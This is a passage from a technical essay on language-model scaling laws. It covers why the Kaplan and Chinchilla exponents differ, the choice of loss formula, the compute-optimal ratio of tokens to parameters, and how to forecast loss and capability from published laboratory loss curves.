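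In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song got a similar answer from five tiny models. The exponent was 0.49 both with a constant learning rate and with the learning rate decayed separately for each of six budgets per model.

### The last layer, the warmup and the batch size

Porian and colleagues started from a setup close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time. They used two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

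| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's compute, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| The same, with decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| The same, with tuned settings and no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

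The last two rows are alternatives, and each builds on the third.

The final layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, along with the embeddings, because the two shared the same parameters. The omitted compute is about 10% of the total for Porian's largest models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need much less compute than they did, which made them look like the best choice at small compute budgets. This apparent advantage faded as budgets grew, so the best model size appeared to rise faster with compute than it does.

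Training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from a very low value. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At small compute budgets, the best run would have ended at about that point or earlier. Getting past the warmup required training on more tokens, and therefore using a smaller model, so the measured best model size again rose too steeply with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

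Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens, so a small model with a small compute budget got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size, learning rate and β₂ (which controls how long the optimizer remembers past gradients) on models of up to 108 million parameters, then extrapolated the trends to larger models. With these settings, the exponent was within 0.6% of one half.

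The corrections lowered the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.10, so no single one explains the gap. Each correction's share also depends on the order of the corrections and on the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then published 0.73 after adjusting for batch size by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. By their formula, a run that ended at a loss of 4 could have reached it with about a third of the compute, and a run that ended at 3 with about two thirds. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but undid the other two corrections, they got 0.717. Kaplan's adjustment had therefore already corrected for most of the tuning problem, and the last layer and the warmup account for nearly all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

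### How much can counting explain?

Pearce and Song argue that counting explains almost the whole gap. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, embedding parameters increase with the width of the model and the rest with its cube. The total is then

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. The sizes of the Chinchilla models give ω ≈ 47,500, so embeddings are half of the total at about 10 million parameters. Pearce and Song put this total into the additive form and found the best N for each budget, leaving embeddings out of the compute as Kaplan and colleagues had.

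The resulting formula is no longer a power law, because its local exponent changes with model size. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the exponent is nearly 1 for models with a few million parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion, and it approaches 0.51 for very large models. A single power law fitted across Kaplan's range of model sizes has an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants.

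In a more direct experiment, they trained models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters and analysed the same runs twice. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

This leaves nothing for the warmup effect that Porian and colleagues measured to explain. The calculation probably overstates the role of counting. It applies the additive form to models more than a hundred times smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and the experiment used models in the range where embeddings matter most. Tuning also had some effect in the experiment, where using one learning rate for all five models gave an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.49.

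The two studies also reported different rates at which loss falls with compute, for similar reasons. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 before their batch-size adjustment, while the refitted Chinchilla constants imply 0.178 for the reducible loss. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's curve at Kaplan's scale, without embeddings or a loss floor, they got 0.069.

In Porian's runs, two of Kaplan's errors nearly cancelled. The long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small runs, while leaving a layer out of the compute count understated the compute they used. As a result, the Kaplan-style setup gave almost the same curve of best loss against compute as the fully corrected one. A laboratory could therefore have an accurate loss curve and still choose the wrong model size.

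### Is the formula partly to blame?

Videau and colleagues point out that these explanations all correct the fitting but keep the additive form. Their runs set the learning rate and batch size by a rule that depends on model size and data, yet the additive form still fits poorly in the corners of the grid. They conclude that the form itself is wrong there.

The additive loss formula can't explain the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. For each compute budget, Porian and colleagues trained several model sizes, interpolated between their losses and chose the size with the lowest loss, without assuming any formula for the loss. Two of Hoffmann's three estimates didn't use the additive formula either.

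The choice of formula affects the exponent less than Porian's corrections do. On the Farseer grid, Videau and colleagues estimated the best split directly from the slopes of the loss, which implies that the best model size grows as about C^0.57. The Skaling law gives an exponent of about 0.56 and the additive form about 0.49, a difference of about 0.07, compared with a shift of 0.34 from all of Porian's corrections together. The direction of this difference is not general, because on Meta's own grid the Skaling constants give an exponent slightly below one half.

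Bad tuning could also look like an interaction between model size and data. The additive form predicts too low a loss for lopsided runs. If a laboratory tunes its settings at 20 tokens per parameter and uses them at every ratio, the lopsided runs will probably be the worst tuned, which would also make their losses higher than the form predicts. Porian and colleagues tuned only at that ratio. They estimated from their sweeps that perfect tuning at every ratio would change their exponent little, but they did not test how it would affect the shape of the loss surface.

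The four-run test from the discussion of interaction could separate the two explanations. Its result, I, is zero if the additive formula is right. A laboratory could calculate I twice, first using a common rule to choose the settings for all four runs and then using the best settings for each run. If tuning shrinks I to the level of noise, the interaction came from the settings, but if I stays the same, the formula is wrong. Random variation of 0.02 in each loss gives I a typical error of 0.04, so detecting the −0.10 in the earlier example would take a few repeats.

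The best evidence so far favours a real interaction. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* tuned every combination of size and data separately, and the additive form still did worse than the Skaling law. The project released all of its runs, so anyone can make the comparison without new training.

A formula can also seem to fail because it was fitted badly. Kricheli and colleagues blamed the Kaplan form's poor predictions mainly on its shape, but in 183 of their 900 fits of that form, the optimizer never moved N_c and D_c from their starting values.

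Both explanations can be true, because they apply to different predictions. Counting, warmup and tuning mostly affect the best model size estimated from small runs, and Porian and colleagues expect all three problems to fade with scale. The missing interaction mostly affects the predicted loss, and it remains in large runs. Using the same pilots from Meta's grid, the Skaling law predicted the largest runs far better than the additive form did. That would be hard to explain if bad tuning of the pilots had caused the additive form's error.

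### How hard small models are to tune

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, which first appeared in August 2026, Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning a scaling-law fit needs. They tried random hyperparameter settings at each scale, fitted the additive form to the best runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and tested the fit on models with up to 268 million. With 4 settings per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16 the fit was unreliable, with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

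Small models need more tuning attempts because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This is a loose target, equal to about 0.3 nats per token. Four random attempts have a 28% chance of reaching it for the small model and a 73% chance for the large one. A laboratory that makes the same number of attempts at every size will tune its small models less well and measure too steep a slope.

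Lourie and colleagues also estimated γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in hyperparameter space that affect the loss near its minimum. They found that γ fell toward one as models grew. With M random attempts, the closest one to the best setting lies at a distance of about M^(−1/γ). The loss rises with the square of that distance, so the excess loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the number of attempts cuts the excess by a factor of 16 if γ is 1, but only by a factor of about 2.5 if γ is 3.

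Heavy tuning at small scale takes relatively little compute, though. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million, so 256 tuning runs at the smaller size use less than half a percent of the compute of the large run.

Predicting the best settings for a large model from the relation between settings and loss in small ones would take even less compute. Lourie and colleagues tried many models of how this relation changes with scale, and none worked consistently. Simple models captured the coarse features but not the details, and a model that ignored any change with scale was hard to beat. They therefore tune each scale separately. The failure is less of a problem for large models, because one reason for it is that settings matter less there and leave little variation to predict.

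Tuning for each combination of model size and data, instead of once per size, halved the squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced it by 98%. The learning-rate schedule therefore strongly affects loss predictions but hardly changes the best split of compute between model size and data.

### Setting the learning rate and batch size first

The OpenEuroLLM study is less ambitious. It predicts only the best settings, not the whole surface, in four steps:

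1. For each model size and data budget, train with a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and extend the grid if the best run lies on its edge.
2. Fit a quadratic surface to the losses and take its lowest point. This averages out some of the noise between runs.
3. Fit power laws to these points. The best batch size grew as N^0.145·D^0.460, and the best learning rate as N^(−0.417)·D^0.086.
4. Check the power laws on a larger model that was not in the fit.

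For the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model, the predicted learning rate was off by 28% on average and the batch size by 10%, compared with the minima of the quadratic surfaces fitted to that model's own runs. The study also excluded runs whose warmup would have taken more than 30% of training, which avoids Kaplan's problem with long warmups.

The loss fit came afterwards and used the lowest measured loss at each size and budget, including for the held-out model. The fit's small error on that model is therefore the error for a model the team had tuned directly. A laboratory that can train its large model only once has to take its settings from the power laws, and any errors in those settings would add to the loss.

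The study also tested whether runs could skip the final decay of the learning rate to save compute, since the decay took up about 79% of the study's compute. The benefit of the decay grew with model size and training length, so a fit to runs without it would have the wrong slope. The best learning rate judged before the decay also differed by up to a factor of four from the best one judged after it.

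Tuning rules from other laboratories are not a safe substitute for tuning the small runs directly. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the OpenEuroLLM rule gives a learning rate of about 0.0005, the rule that Videau and colleagues followed gives 0.0011, and Porian's gives 0.0018. Some of this difference comes from batch size and architecture, which is also why a rule may fail under a new recipe. Even within the OpenEuroLLM runs, the best learning rate rose with more data when the batch size could also change, but fell when it was fixed.

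### Checking the pilots

A laboratory can re-tune at every model size, or it can use a rule for choosing settings and show that the rule transfers across sizes. To test a rule, it can search for better settings at the smallest and largest pilot sizes and measure how much the loss falls. If the loss falls by the same percentage at both sizes, the slope of a log-log line stays almost unchanged. If it falls by 3% at the smallest size and 0.5% at the largest, the original slope is too steep, and the laboratory should re-tune the small runs before fitting the line.

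If the fit will cover both very low and very high ratios of tokens to parameters, the same check is worth making at each extreme. Otherwise, a rule tuned at one ratio can produce an apparent interaction.

The smoothness of the results is also a clue to whether the runs were well tuned. In Porian's experiments, only the tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. For a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the compute of the main experiments, the curve gives a loss of about 3.0, and the measured loss was 2.943. But adding two more points to the fit lowered the estimated floor from 2.01 to 1.68, so good tuning did not make the floor easier to determine.

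## What the errors mean for compute plans and forecasts

Laboratories use a fitted law to divide a compute budget between model size and data, and to forecast how good later models will be. A formula that predicts the loss within 1% can still lead to a poor split, because the best split depends on how quickly the loss falls as model size or data increases, not on the loss itself.

### The best split under the additive form

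With a fixed budget C, a model with N parameters can read D = C/(6N) tokens. The additive form then contains only one unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, making the model 1% larger lowers the parameter penalty by exactly as much as reading 1% less text raises the data penalty. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the best size and the best ratio of tokens to parameters:

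N* = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D*/N* = [βB/(αA)]^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the optimal split of Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The Skaling law has the same solution. Its loss is u^k + E, where u is the sum of the two penalties. Because u^k is lowest wherever u is lowest, the outer exponent k does not appear in the solution. The constants still have to come from a Skaling fit.

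The ratio grows or shrinks with compute according to α − β. Rules such as "20 tokens per parameter" assume that the two exponents are equal, so one ratio is best at every scale. The next table shows the effect of a small difference between them. The last column multiplies the budget by 10,000, roughly the increase from a large pilot run to a frontier model.

| Runs and formula | α | β | Exponent of D*/N* in compute | Change in D*/N* |
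|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, original additive fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | +0.09 | × 2.2 |
| Chinchilla runs, additive refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | −0.03 | × 0.8 |
| Farseer grid, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | +0.03 | × 1.3 |
| Farseer grid, Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.11 | × 0.4 |
| Meta's grid, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.05 | × 1.5 |
| Meta's grid, Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | +0.07 | × 2.0 |

(For the Farseer grid, the exponents are the ones that Videau and colleagues report. The rounded values of α and β would give +0.06 and −0.10.)

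Two fits to the Chinchilla data give opposite trends for the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters as compute grows. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 on β/(α + β), which means an error of 0.04 on the ratio's exponent, so their refit is compatible with either a slowly falling or a slowly rising ratio. The ratio also depends on B/A raised to a power of about 2.8 with the refitted constants, so overestimating B/A by 20% raises the recommended ratio by about two thirds at every budget.

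### Rising, falling or flat

Three analyses of the Farseer grid disagree about how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. *Predictable Scale* finds that 20 tokens per parameter is right only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs and that the best ratio rises steadily above that range. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive form to the same runs and got a nearly constant ratio, while their Skaling fit gives a ratio that falls as C^(−0.11).

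Videau and colleagues estimated the ratio directly from the slopes of the loss, and it falls there too. At the best split, the log-slopes in N and D are equal, and the points where they match gave exponents of −0.14 and −0.15, close to Skaling's and opposite in sign to the additive form's. This estimate is the strongest evidence available that the ratio falls on this grid, though it covers only the range of the runs.

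The rise that *Predictable Scale* reports is harder to check, because the Farseer formula has no closed-form solution for the best split. Minimizing the formula numerically with the published constants gives about 11 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs and about 14 at 10²². This rise is weak, and rounding in the constants could shift each figure by a factor of two.

At larger compute budgets, the formula is no longer useful for choosing model size and training data. As N grows without limit, U(N) and the data exponent A(N) both tend to zero, and B(N) tends to e^(−6.287), or about 0.002. The predicted loss therefore tends to 0.002 bits per character however little text the model reads. At any fixed budget, the predicted loss is lowest for an endlessly large model trained on almost no text, and the sensible split between model size and data is only a local minimum. At 10²² FLOPs, that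 minimum is a loss of 0.427, for a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens. But the formula predicts a lower loss of 0.406 for a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, which is implausible. With the rounded constants, the local minimum has disappeared by 10²³ FLOPs.

*Predictable Scale* also points out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak support for a rising optimum, because developers also want smaller models, which are cheaper to run after training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that for this reason frontier models can be up to 100 times overtrained relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

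Skaling's constants for Meta's grid give a rising ratio, so a coupled formula does not necessarily imply a falling one. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and architecture.

### What a wrong ratio costs

Videau and colleagues report that the additive and Skaling recommendations differ by roughly ten times at one order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, and by a hundred times at frontier scale. The published exponents can't produce gaps that large on their own. They differ by 0.14, which widens the gap by a factor of 1.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The gap must therefore already be about sevenfold at the edge of the grid, and most of it must come from A and B. If the gap is tenfold one order of magnitude beyond the data, the exponents alone would widen it to about thirtyfold at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

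Loss changes slowly around the best split, so even a large error in the ratio may waste only a moderate amount of compute. Since D/N = C/(6N²) at a fixed budget, a ratio ten times too high or too low means a model about 3.2 times too small or too large. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the costs are:

| Error in tokens per parameter | Increase in reducible loss | Compute needed to make up for it |
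|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8% | 1.04 times |
| 10 times | 9% | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 36% | about 5.5 times |

Skaling's constants for the Farseer grid also give 1.6 for a tenfold error. The figure is about 2.3 on Meta's grid, where the exponents are larger.

For a laboratory, getting the ratio right at pilot scale matters more than knowing exactly how the best ratio changes with compute, at least until the exponents differ by much more than they do here. Many developers, including DeepSeek, pick one ratio and keep it as they scale. If Skaling is right about the Farseer grid, a laboratory that finds the best ratio at pilot scale and keeps it through a 10,000-fold increase in compute ends up with a ratio 2.8 times too high, and needs about 10% more compute as a result. Starting with a ratio that is wrong by a factor of ten requires 60% more.

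The level is also easier to test. Model sizes and data budgets on the Farseer grid both increase in steps of √2, so runs with the same N·D, and therefore the same compute, lie along diagonals. Anyone can find the lowest loss on each diagonal in the released results without fitting a formula. Neighbouring runs on a diagonal differ by a factor of two in their ratio of data to parameters, and the minimum is flat, so this will not locate the optimum precisely, but it should be enough to choose between recommendations that differ by a factor of five or seven.

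Settling the trend requires new runs. The simplest test would train two models with about 4 × 10²² FLOPs each, one at each recommended ratio. If one formula is right, the model trained at the other formula's ratio should have about 9% more reducible loss in Chinchilla's terms. Together the runs would use 8 × 10²² FLOPs, compared with 5 × 10²² for all the pilots that Videau and colleagues fitted. Each run would need settings tuned at its own ratio, and both groups would have to count parameters the same way, since *Predictable Scale* leaves out embeddings. A sweep of five or six sizes at the same budget would be better, because two runs can show which recommendation is less wrong but not where the optimum is.

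### A law belongs to a recipe

A fitted scaling law gives the return on more compute with everything else held fixed, so a forecast for next year's model also has to account for any improvements in the training text, optimizer or architecture.

Patel and Han measured how much such changes were worth. They took the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses, because models trained on different text are better at predicting different things. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Someone who fitted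 a scaling law in 2019 and extrapolated it perfectly, but assumed the recipe and data would stay the same, would have overestimated the compute needed in 2025 by that factor.

Small runs can give the wrong estimate of a new recipe's benefit at large scale if the recipe doesn't shift the whole curve by a constant factor. Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to help large models less, because small models have little capacity and benefit most from it. Small runs can also underestimate a benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods whose benefit grows with compute. In his invented example, splitting a model into specialized parts and using only some of them for each token cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested this method only on small pilot runs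 would probably reject it.

The factor also depends on the kind of text. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the startup Magic, fits a curve of loss against compute to Magic's own recipe and compares it with other developers' models. By Magic's figures, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used 47 times as much compute as Magic's recipe would need for the same loss on private code, 35 times as much on research papers, and 15 times as much on mathematics. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the factors were 48, 45 and 127. Magic has an interest in reporting large factors, but the variation across kinds of text is informative even if the factors are overstated. Magic draws its curve as a dashed line beyond the largest run to mark the extrapolation, which many scaling plots don't do.

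### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no loss figures from the leading laboratories. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, then proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress. It reports the log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newer models have scored below 0.8.

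METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because the loss flattens as it approaches its floor. If the loss starts at 0.9 with a floor of 0.3, and compute grows fast enough to remove 0.156 in the first year, growing compute by the same factor in the second year removes only 0.115.

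The record still doesn't refute the formulas, because its horizontal axis shows dates and it gives no compute figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a post that welcomed the data, asked for the same plot with training FLOPs. Without them, we can only estimate how fast compute would have had to grow if nothing else had changed. This table assumes a starting loss of 0.90 and a reducible loss that falls with compute C as C^(−0.178), the exponent that the Chinchilla refit implies. That exponent comes from a different training recipe and a different kind of text, so the figures are only illustrative.

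| Assumed floor | Growth in compute per year for a drop of 0.022 | For a drop of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |

If there were no floor, tripling compute each year would explain the new rate without any change of recipe, but with a floor of 0.5 it almost certainly would not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor among the problems with its own measure.

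The recipe did change, and the compute probably changed with it. The forum user gw, in a reply to METR's analysis (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once, with spare compute to scale it further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the kink shows a backlog clearing, and extrapolating the steeper line would be a mistake, because the loss would fall quickly until the backlog ran out and then more slowly. The account is plausible, but gw does not claim to know that it is true, and the loss record is not enough to tell a clearing backlog from a lasting speed-up.

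The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more characters into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise while the model improves. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the slow decline before 2026 would look slower than it was. Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte. The held-out set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that, and a sevenfold change in slope is large for an artifact, but only a few of the 13 models lie after the break.

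A clean test would need several models trained with one recipe at different compute budgets, with the forecast written down before the largest run. OpenAI surely has such data. Published losses instead come from models that include every improvement their developers could find. This helps laboratories build better models, but the resulting losses are very poorly suited to testing a formula.

### From loss to capability

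Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of them: laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, and they would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. Pretraining loss does not reflect this later stage.

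OpenAI models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. Even a perfect prediction of the next model's loss would therefore leave its score uncertain by more than the 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

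Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a sharply lower loss, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each laboratory measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. This suggests that much of the recent progress came from changes in the training recipe, which a scaling law leaves out.

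### What to report with a forecast

A laboratory might want to predict the loss of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter, which works out to 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to Meta's grid, the additive form predicts a loss of 1.89 and the Skaling law predicts 1.61. Reporting only one of these numbers would hide the 0.28 gap between them.

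| What to report | In this example |
|---|---|
| Fitting range | 94 runs, with models from 134 million to under 2.8 billion parameters |
| Distance beyond it | About 100 times the parameters of the largest pilot, and 10,000 times the compute of the largest run on the grid |
| Rival formulas | Additive 1.89, Skaling 1.61 |
| Record on held-out runs | Errors of 5.17% and 0.70% on three runs at about 10²² FLOPs |
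| Recipe | One architecture and data mixture, with learning rate and batch size set by a rule |
| Interval | At least 1.6 to 1.9 |

The interval has to cover both formulas' forecasts, because they differ by 0.28 nats, while refitting a single formula barely changes its floor. Skaling's forecast is below the additive form's floor of 1.75, so under the additive form, no amount of compute would reach it.

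The results on held-out runs are a reason to favour the lower forecast, but those runs reached only a thousandth of the target compute. A forecaster could reasonably put the most likely value nearer 1.6 and keep the upper end at 1.9. Another option is to train one more model at 10²³ FLOPs, where the two formulas already differ by about 0.2 nats.

The forecast in this example has no date. To add one, the laboratory has to predict its future budget and its future training recipe separately, and state how much of the expected improvement comes from each.
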